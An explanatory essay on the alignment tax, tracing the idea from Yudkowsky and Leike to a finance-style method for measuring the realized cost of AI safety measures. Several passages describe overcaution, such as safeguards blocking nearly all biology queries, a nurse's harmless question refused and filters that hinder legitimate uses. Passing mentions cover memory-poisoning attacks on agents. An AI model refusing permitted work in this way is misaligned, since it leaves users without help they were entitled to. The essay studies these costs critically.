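# The realized cost of AI safety measures compared with their cost on paper

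## What is the alignment tax?

The alignment tax, or safety tax, is the extra cost of making an AI system safe or aligned. An aligned system tries to do what the people responsible for it want. Developers usually publish the cost as one number, often an average. When the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that the model's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. But Anthropic had blocked almost all biology queries at launch, as it explained in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), so biologists could hardly use the model for their work.

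The word "tax" is a metaphor, as the French AI safety centre CeSIA points out in its textbook. It covers developers' time, extra computing and lost performance as well as money. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, a topic page on a discussion forum for AI safety, describes two extremes, the first being no tax, where nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system. The other is the maximum tax, where alignment removes all of the system's performance and the only choice is between an unaligned system and none. Real systems presumably fall somewhere between.

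### What happens to a request

Much of the alignment tax arises during inference, which is when a trained model runs to answer a request. Providers commonly charge for inference by the token, a short piece of text such as a word or part of a word. A safety method that works during inference can increase both the cost of inference and the latency, which is the time a user waits for the answer. For example, *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) presents a method that adjusts a model's choice of words as it writes. On one small model, the method raised the time per answer from 3.3 to 16.9 seconds.

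Many providers also run a classifier alongside the main model. The classifier is a separate model, or a small component that reads the main model's internal state, and it flags requests, answers or actions as risky. The provider can refuse a flagged request or send it to a less capable model, called a fallback. A classifier can also produce a false positive, which means it flags something harmless, such as a nurse's question about what dose of a common painkiller is poisonous.

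Researchers mostly compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems with a scoring rule. A benchmark score reflects the nurse's lost answer only if the test includes questions like the nurse's.

### From added time to lost points

The idea of an alignment tax began as a claim about development time. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, argued that an aligned artificial general intelligence needs extra code and testing, and that its builders cannot always use the fastest methods. He compared a responsible project that hurries where it can with a rival that takes every shortcut, assuming both have the same ideas and similar computing power. He proposed that the responsible project would take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less. Much of his support came from other fields of engineering, such as rocketry, where he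 thought most of the cost goes into keeping the rocket from exploding. The figure was a judgement by analogy, since nobody had built either kind of AI.

Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, brought the term into use. The first use recorded in Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry is from a talk he gave in August 2019, published in 2020, in which he credited the idea to Yudkowsky and described the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". According to a summary on the EA Forum, a site for the effective altruism movement, Christiano distinguished two ways of dealing with the tax. One is to pay it, by persuading individual developers to do so or by helping groups of them to coordinate. The other is to reduce it, by advancing kinds of algorithm that are easier to align or by making existing ones easier to align. Both require knowing roughly how large the tax is, since a small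 one needs little coordination and a large one may need a great deal.

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) measured the alignment tax in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They gave models of different sizes the same tests with and without a prompt of about 4,600 words, which contained 14 fictional conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. On two sets of Python programming problems, the smaller models did significantly worse with the prompt, while models with 13 and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) did noticeably better. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt lowered scores slightly at every model size. Formatting details changed the Lambada scores far more than the prompt did, which suggests that such differences are fragile. Askell and colleagues also cautioned that heavier interventions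 than a prompt might well reduce performance.

Three months later, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) presented InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by training GPT-3 further on human demonstrations and ratings. The paper described the technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as "low-tax" and said this matters because "any technique with a high tax might not see adoption."

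Researchers now often define the tax as a difference between two scores. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) subtracts the score after safety training from the score before it:

$$\text{tax} = P_{\text{before}} - P_{\text{after}},$$

where P is the model's score on a suite of general tests. A model that improves has a negative tax. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) has a narrower definition, under which only a drop in reasoning ability counts and an improvement simply means no tax. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) counts something else again, the loss of usefulness on harmless requests that the model should have answered. These definitions can disagree about the same model. One that still solves every mathematics problem but turns the nurse away pays nothing by the *SAVeR$^2$* definition, and pays by the other.

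### Leike's three taxes

Jan Leike, who was then working on alignment at OpenAI, proposed a broader scheme in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a blog post from around January 2023. He defined the taxes as follows:

- **Performance tax:** a loss of performance caused by alignment, compared with an unaligned baseline. If the unaligned model scores Z on some capability and the aligned one scores a lower Z′, there is a performance tax on that capability.
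- **Development tax:** the effort and expense of aligning the model, including researchers' time, computing and payments to the people who give feedback on its answers.
- **Time-to-deployment tax:** the calendar time it takes to turn a pretrained model, one that has only learned to predict text, into a sufficiently aligned one.

An earlier post, AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness*, had sorted safety proposals along similar lines, by performance, cost and date.

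It is hard to put a price on a two-point drop on a benchmark, so Leike suggested converting the drop into extra computing. If the aligned model needs T% more computing at inference to raise its score from Z′ back to the original model's Z, the tax is T%. For example, if the aligned model matches the original only when it answers every question twice and someone keeps the better answer, the tax is 100%. If it needs four attempts on a tenth of its tasks, Leike puts the tax at 40%. That is right if the four attempts follow a failed first one, but if they include the first, the tax is 30%. The conversion doesn't work for safeguards that filter out answers, because no amount of extra computing at inference can recover a blocked answer.

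Leike had only rough numbers for the other two taxes. He guessed that InstructGPT's total development cost was 5–20% of GPT-3's, and noted that most of this cost does not depend on the size of the model. Aligning GPT-3 took about nine months. By the time he wrote, OpenAI could do a fairly good job in three months because it could reuse code and data. He expected more capable models to need new techniques, which would cancel some of the time saved.

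According to Leike, how much a given tax matters depends on who is competing. Business customers who reach a model through their own software can switch suppliers easily, so he thought even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in that market. His example was OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with cautious restrictions that hindered some legitimate uses. Its rivals Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer restrictions and spread more widely, although he warned that the products also differed in other ways. A developer might accept a much higher tax on AI systems that do alignment research, because they have no such customers. If that research would cost 1% of the price of developing the next model, a 1,000% tax would raise it to 11%.

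### Safety tax functions

Leike's figures each measure the tax for one model at one moment. In *Safety tax functions*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) asked how the tax changes as a technology grows more powerful. Each level of capability C requires some level of safety S to avert the danger. If both are measured by the investment they take, the ratio of S to C is a tax rate, so a developer who spends $10 on safety for every $100 on capability pays 10%.

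Some problems have a solution that keeps working. Fire-resistant materials protect much larger buildings than their inventors had in mind, so S levels off while C keeps rising, and the rate falls. In computer security, new infrastructure opens new ways to attack, so S has to keep rising. Many problems are a mixture of the two. Error-correcting codes solved the problem of noisy signals, but they still make every message slightly less efficient.

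Cotton-Barratt expects the tax rate to start low, since weak technologies need little safety work, and typically to peak before settling at a long-run level once nothing important is left to discover. He thinks the height of the peak matters most for whether developers can coordinate to do the safety work, followed by how suddenly the peak arrives, how long it lasts and where the rate settles. The rate also depends on how much risk people will tolerate, so he draws a separate curve for each level of tolerated risk. The curves lie far apart when nobody knows how hard the safety problem is, which may be true of AI. A claim that the tax is 5% is therefore incomplete without saying how capable the system is and how much risk remains.

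His curves are illustrations without data. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, proposed a version that researchers can measure. Canale fixes a safety target for one type of risk, such as a maximum rate of successful attacks, and asks how much effort it takes to reach that target on models of different sizes:

$$B_r(N) = a_r N^{\alpha_r}$$

Here B_r is the burden for risk r, N is the model's capability (its size, for instance), and a_r and α_r are constants to be estimated. If the budget grows in proportion to N, safety's share of it shrinks when the exponent α_r is below 1 and grows when it is above 1.

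Canale reanalysed public data on classifiers built from Pythia, a family of open language models, using a method fixed in advance. The computing needed to bring the success rate of attacks below 10% grew with model size with an exponent of 0.60, so a model ten times larger needs about four times as much. A pilot on the Qwen2.5 models gave exponents of −0.05 for correcting false answers and 0.48 for correcting risky attitudes that the models expressed. For sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, the estimate was 0.89, too uncertain to tell whether the true value is above or below 1. Canale makes no claim about the most advanced models, which is reasonable because small models can give estimates that are too low. This happens if a burden is the sum of several such power laws, since the fastest-growing term dominates only at large sizes.

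### Gross and net figures

A gross cost is the cost before adjustments and a net cost is the cost after them, as with pay before and after deductions. Suppose a household buys a burglar alarm for $300, including fitting. In the first year, two false alarms lead to call-out fees of $50 each, and one of the owners loses $100 in pay by waiting an afternoon for the engineer. The gross cost is $300 and the net cost is $500. If the alarm had also let the household cancel a $250 contract with a security guard, the net cost would have been $250, less than the gross cost. Any burglary the alarm prevents is counted separately, as protection.

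The paper cost of an AI safety measure is the cost its developers estimate or publish. It may leave out losses that appear only in real use, such as wrongly blocked work, waiting, or customers who stay away. The realized cost includes these losses, because it is the value lost once the measure is in use, compared with the same system without it.

InstructGPT shows how the realized cost of a safety measure can be lower or higher than its cost on paper. The model scored worse on some benchmarks for question answering and translation, and OpenAI's researchers recovered most of the loss by mixing the original training data back in. Yet Leike reports that most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to models of similar size without the alignment training, and that human raters on average preferred even a version with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. The benchmarks did not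 measure a large gain in ease of use. Leike adds that this comparison leaves out content restrictions, which may make a model less useful when it refuses legitimate requests.

An average can mislead even when it includes every loss. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated*, a 2026 forum post, argues that developers could reserve expensive, very safe agents for the fewer than 1% of tasks that carry catastrophic risk. If 1% of tasks cost ten times as much and the rest cost the same as before, the average rises by only 9%. That is a good bargain for the developer, but someone whose whole job consists of such tasks could pay up to ten times as much, depending on how much of the increase the developer passes on.

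### Who relies on the figures

A lab needs cost estimates to choose between safeguards. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic had to weigh a very broad biology filter against holding the model back for weeks or months while it built a narrower one. A lab that underestimates how much a filter hinders its users will lose some of them to competitors, and may then loosen the filter in a hurry. A lab that overestimates this may delay a model needlessly or release it with less protection than was practical.

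Regulators face the same uncertainty less directly, because they set rules for systems that other people run. A rule that seems to have a low average cost can have a high cost for people whom the tests barely covered. For this reason, *Who Pays More for Safety?* measures the cost separately for each language. It also compares each aligned model with an unaligned baseline so that weak ability in a language is not mistaken for a cost of safety. The harm from an inflated estimate is harder to see, because the regulator drops or weakens the rule and nobody finds out what it would really have cost.

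Researchers use the alignment tax figure to argue for a method, since developers are more likely to adopt one whose tax looks low. If a low figure came from a test without real users, a developer may adopt the method and then switch it off when users complain. A figure that overstates the tax can lead developers to reject a good method. A developer who judged InstructGPT in 2022 only by its lost benchmark points would have rejected the model that most customers preferred.

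## How can the realized cost of a safety measure be defined?

Investors have a standard way of comparing a decision on paper with its result. The paper return assumes that a share is bought immediately at today's price. But buying it takes time and costs money, and part of the order may never go through. *The Implementation Shortfall* (Perold, 1988) gave the resulting loss its name and defined it as the return on a paper portfolio minus the return on the real one.

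Leinweber (2002), in *Using Information From Trading In Trading And Portfolio Management*, credits Treynor with suggesting the comparison in 1981. The paper portfolio is an imaginary one that holds everything the investor decided to hold, bought at the moment of decision at a price halfway between what buyers were offering and what sellers were asking, with no commissions or taxes. Leinweber's example is Value Line, which recommended shares in a newsletter and also ran a fund. From 1979 to 1991, the recommendations returned 26.2% a year on paper. The fund made the same trades slightly later and returned 16.1%.

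### The parts of the shortfall

Suppose a manager decides to buy 1,000 shares at $50 each. By the time the order goes out, the price is $50.20. The trader gets only 800 shares, at $50.50 each, and pays $20 in fees. The price ends at $51. On paper the manager gains $1 on each of 1,000 shares, or $1,000. The actual gain is 50 cents on each of 800 shares minus the fees, or $380. The shortfall is therefore $620, made up as follows:

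| Part | Calculation | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | 800 × ($50.20 − $50.00) | $160 |
| Execution | 800 × ($50.50 − $50.20) | $240 |
| Unfilled shares | 200 × ($51.00 − $50.00) | $200 |
| Fees | | $20 |
| Total | | $620 |

The delay term was added later, and AnalystPrep's *Measurement and Determination of Cost of Trade*, a study guide for finance exams, attributes it to Wagner (1991). Without it, delay and execution would be a single $400 item, and nobody could tell whether the manager's office lost the money by delaying the order or the trader lost it by paying too much.

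The same loss can be divided in other ways. Charging the delay to all 1,000 shares raises the delay cost to $200 and lowers the cost of the unfilled shares to $160, because their loss is then measured from $50.20. The total is still $620. Bhuyan, Singh and Khandoker (2017) compared the schemes of Perold, of Wagner and Edwards, and of Kissell in *Implementation Shortfall in Transaction Cost Analysis*, and found that all three give the same shortfall.

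Fees are the only part of the $620 that is billed. In AnalystPrep's own example, a purchase of 100,000 shares has a shortfall of $42,500, of which fees are only $3,750. *Transactions Costs*, a guide by Hedayati, Hurst and Stamelos for the investment firm AQR, calls such costs explicit and the rest implicit. It notes that the industry has no standard way of reporting either, so a manager who reports only explicit costs can look more skilled than one who reports both. According to Financial Planning's *House Takes Hard Look at Soft Dollars, Fees*, Wagner told the US House of Representatives he believed that total transaction cost was the largest cost investors bear over time, and that nobody disclosed it. The chairman of the fund industry's association replied that every prospectus opens with a clear table of fees and expenses. Both could be right, because a table of fees does not include what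 a fund loses by trading late or at a bad price.

The loss on unfilled shares is the easiest to forget, since no money changes hands. Hasbrouck (2018), in *Trading/transaction cost analysis (TCA)*, imagines a fund that tests two ways of buying shares whose buying and selling prices are ten cents apart. It sends 100 orders to buy at the sellers' asking price, and 100 cheaper orders that wait for a seller to accept the buyers' price. The orders at the asking price all go through, at five cents above the midpoint. Only some of the waiting orders go through, at five cents below it, and the fund concludes it should use more of them. But the waiting orders tend to fail when the price rises, so the fund misses the shares it would most like to have.

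In *Transaction costs*, an earlier set of lecture slides, Hasbrouck (2015) calculated what the fund would pay on average if it eventually had to complete the purchase. The price starts at $10.00 and randomly moves up or down by a cent three times. A patient order at $9.99 succeeds on five of the eight possible paths. On the other three, the fund has to pay $10.01 or $10.03. The average is $10.00, the same as buying immediately. The patient orders looked cheap only because the fund had ignored the ones that failed. A developer that examines only the requests that got through a safety filter will underestimate the filter's cost for the same reason.

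### Applying the method to AI safety

Nobody appears to have published an application of implementation shortfall to AI safety. The version below is an original adaptation, and its terms are not standard. Earlier schemes, such as Leike's three taxes, divided up the cost of safety but did not compare estimates with actual outcomes. A post from AI Impacts used another such scheme to rate the idea of training advanced AI systems to have human values. It rated the idea as very competitive on performance and fairly competitive on cost, but not very competitive on date, because getting it right would probably take longer.

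The nearest relative is a scoring method by Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*. They score a deployed system by the value it delivers per request minus the cost:

$$\text{RADE} = U - \lambda\left(C_{\text{infer}} + C_{\text{retry}} + C_{\text{review}} + \sum_k p_k L_k\right)$$

U is the value of requests that end in a correct result. The three C terms are the costs of computing an answer, retrying and human review. Each failure type k has probability p_k and does damage L_k, and λ converts costs into the same units as value.

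Abbas and colleagues subtract cost from value because dividing value by cost favours systems that do little at low cost. Suppose a correct result is worth $1. One system gets 20% of requests right at one cent per request, and another gets 90% right at ten cents. Dividing gives the cheaper system a score of 20 and the more accurate one a score of 9. Subtracting gives them 19 cents and 80 cents per request, which ranks them as an operator would. A filter so strict that it blocks most work could also look efficient if its developer reported only the cost per answer.

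Realized cost is the difference between two such values, for the same system without and with the safety measure:

$$R = V_{\text{without}} - V_{\text{with}}$$

Here V is the value the system delivers over a given period minus the cost of running it. It leaves out any harm the system does. If P is the paper cost, the implementation gap is

$$G = R - P,$$

which is negative when the measure turns out cheaper than its developers estimated. (In share trading, "realized cost" has a narrower meaning: the shortfall of a trade measured against the midpoint price shortly afterwards, usually five minutes.)

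The realized cost of a safety measure does not depend on the estimate. Hasbrouck shows the equivalent for a fund where one person chooses a share and another trades it, for a total profit of 31 cents a share. Measured from the previous day's closing prices, the choice of share lost 5 cents and the trading made 36 cents. Measured from opening prices, the choice lost 70 cents and the trading made $1.01. The total profit is 31 cents either way. Likewise, a lab that publishes a more pessimistic estimate narrows the gap between estimated and realized cost without reducing the realized cost.

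Most parts of the shortfall have a fairly direct counterpart:

- Fees correspond to extra computing and staff, which appear in the lab's own accounts.
- Execution corresponds to answers that arrive but are slower or weaker than they would have been.
- Unfilled shares correspond to blocked work.
- Delay corresponds to late release. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* points out that each day of delay has a commercial cost if customers would have paid for the unaligned model.

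Developers sometimes list several of these together. *Parallax* (2026) presents a security design for AI agents, which are systems that carry out actions as well as write text. It lists the design's costs as added delay, wrongly blocked actions and the engineering work needed to maintain it, and treats the rate of wrongly blocked actions as the most important figure in practice.

Market impact is harder to apply to safety measures. A large buy order pushes up the price as it goes through, so the buyer pays more for the last shares than for the first. Similarly, a safety measure can change how people use a service, as they learn what the service refuses and then reword their requests, go elsewhere or stop asking. *Parallax* gives the precedent of overly aggressive antivirus software, which users disabled because it kept interrupting their work.

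### Choosing the baseline

Because of market impact, traders can understate a cost when they measure it against a price that their own trades have moved. Hedayati and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a share that trades at $80.05 before a large purchase and closes the day at $84.98. A broker who guarantees the closing price can report a cost of zero, though the buyer has paid $4.93 a share more than the price before the order. An AI lab makes the same mistake if it measures a safety filter's cost against its current traffic. Once biologists have stopped using a model that blocks biology requests, the filter has little left to block and seems to cost almost nothing.

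A baseline that moves in steps can also hide much of the cost. Hedayati and colleagues give the example of buying 120 shares in a rising market. The purchase costs $192 when measured from the price at the time of the original decision, but only $66 if the trader splits the order into three and measures each part from the price when that part began. A lab that adds safeguards release by release, and compares each release only with the one before, can miss much of the total cost in the same way. If each comparison ends before users have reacted and the next begins after they have, no comparison includes their reaction.

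Comparing a service with itself before the safety measure existed also captures the effects of everything else that changed in the meantime. Gang Hu's *Measures of Implicit Trading Costs and Buy-Sell Asymmetry* (2004) shows how large these effects can be. Hu measured the cost of institutional trades from the previous day's closing price and split it into two components. Market movement alone accounted for 90.4% of the variation in cost, while the price the trader obtained, compared with the average price over the trading period, accounted for only 5.7%. Hu concluded that measuring from the previous day's close suits questions about the cost of an investment strategy but is a poor way to judge a trader's performance.

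V_without and V_with have to cover the same period. If a lab's revenue falls in the month after it adds a filter, the cause could just as well be a rival's new model or the school holidays. A lab cannot serve the same users both with and without a measure at the same time, so it has to split its users between two versions or estimate the results of the version it did not run.

### One class for every request

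A single blocked request can appear in a lab's records as a refusal, as a complaint and as part of a fall in revenue. Adding up the records would count the loss several times. To prevent this, one can start from the requests that users would have sent without the measure, and put each of them in exactly one class:

- served under checks, if the main model answers it, perhaps more slowly or less well;
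- sent to a fallback, if a less capable model answers it;
- refused, if the user gets no answer;
- never sent, if the user does not ask because of the measure.

If the service refuses a question and then answers it after the user rewords it, the question counts as served under checks, and the lost time and extra computing count as a slower answer. Abbas and colleagues similarly give full credit for a request that a stronger model or a human reviewer completes after a first failure, and count the extra step as a cost.

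The realized cost is then

$$R = K + \sum_i n_i \ell_i + D - O,$$

where K is the cost of extra computing and staff, n_i is the number of requests in class i and ℓ_i is the average loss on each. D is the loss from releasing late. The classes begin on the day of release, because a request that nobody could make before then is already part of D.

The last term, O, stands for offsets, which are gains that exist only because of the measure. For instance, a hospital might refuse to buy a model without safeguards, so its business would count as an offset. Business from customers who would have bought the model anyway would not count.

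The formula uses numbers of requests, but published rates often count something else. *The Price of Safety* (2026) tested defences against memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants false information in the notes that an AI agent keeps for later use. One defence checked each note that the agent retrieved. On harmless data it dropped 2.2% of the notes it checked, but 14.9% of questions lost at least one note, because the agent retrieves several notes per question. The test detected no loss of accuracy in the answers, so even the larger figure is not a cost. In *Parallax*, by contrast, the rate of wrongly blocked actions is much lower over all turns of a conversation than over the turns in which the agent uses tools, because many turns involve no actions to block.

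The figure of less than 5% that Anthropic reported for Fable 5 is a percentage of sessions. A session may contain one request or fifty, and an interruption may ruin all of it or none of it. To calculate a cost from this figure, one would need to know how many harmless requests the safeguards affected and how much users lost on each.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Without a new safety classifier, a service would receive a million harmless requests a day. Each request costs $0.02 to compute and creates $0.10 of value net of that cost, so the service spends $20,000 a day on computing and creates $100,000 a day of net value. The example ignores harmful requests, since the classifier's purpose is to stop them.

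Before launch, the lab tests the classifier on a fixed set of harmless prompts. The classifier adds 1% to computing costs, or $200 a day. It also wrongly refuses 0.05% of the prompts, which would mean 500 refused requests a day, worth $50. The paper cost is therefore $250 a day.

Real requests are more varied than the test prompts, and the classifier flags many more of them. The lab decides to send flagged requests to a fallback instead of refusing them. Each day 16,000 harmless requests get an answer worth $0.03 less than the main model's, a loss of $480. Users hold back another 5,000 requests because they have learned to expect a poor answer. The full $0.10 value of each is lost, or $500 in total. The lab also pays staff $100 a day to review flagged requests. The other 979,000 requests get the usual answer with no noticeable wait.

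| Cost per day | On paper | In use | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | $200 | $200 | $0 |
| Refused requests | $50 | $0 | −$50 |
| Requests sent to a fallback | $0 | $480 | $480 |
| Requests never sent | $0 | $500 | $500 |
| Review staff | $0 | $100 | $100 |
| Total | $250 | $1,280 | $1,030 |

The realized cost is about five times the cost on paper, even though the lab estimated the cost of computing correctly. (Strictly, computing costs a dollar a day less, because the classifier does not check the 5,000 requests that users don't send.) The realized cost is still only 1.28% of the value of the service, compared with 0.25% on paper.

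Someone who looked only at the lab's records of flagged requests could think the classifier had improved when its cost had risen. Suppose the 5,000 missing requests are ones that the classifier would have flagged. In the first weeks, when users still sent them, it flagged 21,000 harmless requests a day, or 2.1%, and the weaker answers lost $630 a day. Now it flags 1.6% of the harmless requests that arrive, but weaker answers and missing requests together lose $980 a day.

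A loss of three cents per request is also easy to dismiss. Leinweber studied 13,651 share purchases that a large US pension fund made in 1991, worth nearly $2 billion. Small trades that people expected to be cheap caused a disproportionate share of the costs, while large trades cost less than expected. Whether routine requests also cause a disproportionate share of the costs in AI services is an open question, but they could easily do so in this example.

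Cutting one cost may raise another. *Tradable Risk Factors for Institutional and Retail Investors* found a shortfall of 2% to 4% a year for investors who follow several well-known strategies. Part of the shortfall is trading cost, and the rest is what investors give up by changing their portfolios to trade less. In the example, the lab could save $100 a day by using a smaller classifier that halves its extra computing. But if the smaller classifier wrongly sent another 3,300 requests a day to the fallback, the lab would lose almost all of that saving.

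Offsets can reduce the cost. If the classifier attracts customers who send 2,000 requests a day and would otherwise have stayed away, the service gains $200 a day, and the realized cost falls to $1,080. Canceling the cost would take 12,800 such requests a day. If building the classifier had also delayed the launch, the lab would have to add the loss from the delay, either as a single sum or spread over the life of the service.

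### Where the analogy breaks down

Unlike a share, a request to an AI model has no market price. Even for a share, Leinweber explains, the true cost of a trade is the difference between the price the investor paid and the price that would have prevailed without the trade, which nobody can observe. The shortfall is a widely accepted substitute. For AI services the obvious substitute is revenue, but Abbas and colleagues consider it at best a proxy for the value that users receive. A nurse's question about a dangerous dose may bring in a fraction of a cent and be worth far more to the nurse.

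One remedy is to calculate the cost for a range of values, as Abbas and colleagues recommend for their own conversion rate λ. The realized cost would be $830 a day if the 5,000 unsent requests in the example were idle questions worth one cent each, and $5,780 a day if they were worth $1 each. The paper cost is too low across this range, but the size of the gap depends heavily on what the unsent requests were worth.

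Judgements like these leave room for manipulation. Hasbrouck describes a trader whose manager will judge each purchase against the average price on the day trading starts. If the price falls that day, the trader can look good by buying late, because the earlier, higher prices have raised the average. A lab could similarly understate the cost of a filter by measuring it in a quiet week or among users who rarely trigger it. Abbas and colleagues argue that operators should not set such values alone, because they benefit from the result, and that they should at least publish the values with their reasons.

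Another difficulty is that the unprotected system used for comparison may not be a real option. Any investor would accept instant, free trades if they were available, but a lab may have no right to release its model without safeguards, or may consider that too dangerous. The realized cost is then a loss compared with a system the lab could never have offered. If the only acceptable alternative in the example were to keep the service closed, the classifier would make possible $98,720 of value a day.

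For a choice between two safeguards, this difficulty largely disappears. Call their realized costs R_A and R_B. Both start from the same V_without, so it cancels when one subtracts them:

$$R_A - R_B = V_{\text{with B}} - V_{\text{with A}}$$

The lab can therefore tell which of two filters costs less without knowing what an unprotected model would have earned. To decide whether to release at all, it should compare the protected model with the best lawful and acceptable alternative, such as waiting for a narrower filter.

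The costs also fall on different people. In the share example, the investors who own the fund bear the whole $620. With an AI service, part of the loss falls on users and doesn't appear in the lab's accounts. Suppose a request is worth 12 cents to the user, who pays 6 cents for it, and the lab spends 2 cents on computing. If the user never sends the request, the lab loses 4 cents and the user loses 6. If the user pays a fixed monthly subscription instead, the lab saves 2 cents in the short run and the user loses 12. The net loss is 10 cents in both cases, but a lab that sells subscriptions could conclude from its own accounts that blocking work saves money. Abbas and colleagues make the same point about systems that decline to answer, where the operator bears little of the cost and the unfinished work passes to the user.

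Some losses are transfers. Hu stresses that trading is a zero-sum game, in which one side's loss is the other's gain. If a user takes a blocked request to a rival service and gets an equally good answer there, the lab loses a sale, the rival gains one and the user has only the trouble of switching. The 5,000 unsent requests in the example cost society the full $500 only if the users go without an answer. Anyone who gives a figure for realized cost therefore has to say whether it counts the lab's losses, its users' or everyone's.

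### A separate ledger for protection

Realized cost leaves out the harm that a measure prevents. One could price that harm and subtract it like any other benefit, but the result would be hard to interpret. Suppose one classifier costs $1,280 a day and prevents harm worth $1,280, while another costs nothing and prevents nothing. Both have a net cost of zero, so a regulator could not tell from that figure which one prevents harm.

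Abbas and colleagues include harm in their score only where it has a defensible price, as with a refund the system issues by mistake. For severe harms, such as dangerous medical advice, they set a maximum probability instead, and a system that exceeds it fails however much value it delivers. By default, they treat harms to people who never accepted the risk the same way. Realized cost excludes even the harms that have a price, because otherwise a measure's cost would appear to fall whenever the estimate of the harm it prevents rose. A lab choosing how to run a whole service may well prefer the method of Abbas and colleagues.

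The two quantities also differ in how accurately a lab can estimate them. Harmless requests reach the fallback thousands of times a day, and a lab can check a sample of them. A catastrophic misuse of the model may never happen, and reasonable estimates of its probability can differ by a factor of a hundred. Combining the two quantities in one figure makes it as uncertain as the estimate of catastrophe.

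*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes one way to estimate how much protection safeguards provide. The developer estimates the risk if nobody deploys the AI assistant and the risk if it is deployed without safeguards. Tests of the safeguards indicate how much extra time an attacker would need to get around them. The developer uses this, along with an estimate of how much effort attackers are willing to make, to estimate the risk with safeguards in place. Risk could be measured in expected deaths per year or financial damage. Protection is the risk of deployment without safeguards minus the risk with them, and the no-deployment estimate indicates how much of the remaining risk would exist anyway. All of these are forecasts, so the protection safeguards actually provide can differ from the estimate, just as realized cost can differ from cost on paper.

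Cost and protection can also fall together. *Parallax* warns that wrongly blocked work gives users a reason to disable a safety layer. Suppose the service in the example lets customers switch the classifier off, and customers who account for half of every cost in the table do so. The realized cost falls from $1,280 to $640 a day and the gap from $1,030 to $390, which looks like an improvement unless protection is also measured.

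## How much capability does safety training cost?

Safety training changes the model itself, so it can make any answer worse, including answers about arithmetic or French grammar. Researchers usually estimate this loss by subtracting the model's average score on general tests after the training from its average before. They can do this without any users, and anyone who has both models can repeat it. But the result depends on which tests they include, which model counts as "before", and how safe the training made the model.

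### Why learning to refuse can damage other skills

A model's skills depend on parameters called weights, and each weight usually affects many skills. During training, a program measures the model's error on some examples and calculates the gradient, which is how fast the error would change as each weight increased. It then adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. In safety training, the error might be the model's tendency to answer harmful requests. Adjusting the weights to reduce this error can increase the error on other tasks, which developers can't detect from the safety examples alone.

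For a small step of size η, the change in the error on another task is roughly

$$\Delta L_{\text{other}} \approx -\eta\,\langle g_{\text{safety}},\, g_{\text{other}}\rangle,$$

where the two g's are the gradients for safety and for the other task. The angle brackets mean multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. If the total is positive, the step improves both. If it is negative, the model gets safer and worse at the other task.

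*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* presents orthogonal gradient projection, a way to prevent safety training from reducing capability. The developer calculates gradients on a few hundred general examples and removes any part of each safety step that lies along them. For example, a model might have two weights, a safety gradient of (3, 4), and arithmetic that depends only on the second weight. An ordinary step changes both weights and reduces the safety error by about (3² + 4²)η = 25η, where η is the learning rate. A projected step changes only the first weight, which keeps arithmetic intact but reduces the safety error by only about 3²η = 9η, so the model learns safety more slowly.

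The method protects only the skills that the developer thought to include examples of. In one test, ordinary safety training cut a Qwen2.5 model's score on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, from 3.33% to 1.57%. With projection based on examples of helpful conversation, the score was only 1.94%. Adding examples about truthfulness brought it to 3.35%.

### Early results

Researchers noticed that safety training can reduce a model's capabilities long before they had weight averaging as a remedy. OpenAI reduced the losses in InstructGPT by mixing in original training data. Lin and colleagues later found, according to Canale, that the loss behaves like forgetting and that averaging weights also reduces it.

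Huang and colleagues (2025) found that safety training weakened the reasoning of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before giving an answer. They called this loss a "safety tax". *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the most advanced reasoning models often have safety weaknesses equal to or greater than those of models that reason less, so developers cannot rely on reasoning alone to make a model safe.

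### A smaller tax or less safety?

The main experiment in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* shows how hard it is to compare two safety training methods by how much they reduce a model's capability. It trained two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on 10,000 safety examples. The models first learned to imitate good answers, a stage called fine-tuning, and then to prefer the better of two answers. The table gives the results for Llama. StrongReject is a set of harmful requests, and a higher score is safer. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions. The last column is the drop in the average score on six general tests, including IFEval.

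| Training | StrongReject | IFEval | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 56.6 | 67.3 | – |
| Fine-tuning only | 97.3 | 57.1 | 2.3 |
| Fine-tuning only, with projection | 94.8 | 60.3 | 0.6 |
| Both stages | 99.9 | 43.3 | 6.3 |
| Both stages, weights averaged | 83.3 | 62.1 | 1.1 |
| Both stages, general data mixed in | 75.7 | 59.2 | 1.3 |
| Both stages, with projection | 94.5 | 57.7 | 1.4 |

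With both stages, projection cuts the loss from 6.3 points to 1.4. But the projected model is also less safe, and ordinary fine-tuning alone reaches a higher StrongReject score with a loss of 2.3. Compared with fine-tuning alone, projection reduces the loss by about one point rather than five. Mixing in general data also kept the loss small, but it gave up more than half of the safety improvement. Projection still seems to help. With fine-tuning only, it removes most of the loss and lowers the StrongReject score by 2.5 points. It also takes longer. One fine-tuning run took 2 hours 56 minutes with projection and 1 hour 49 minutes without.

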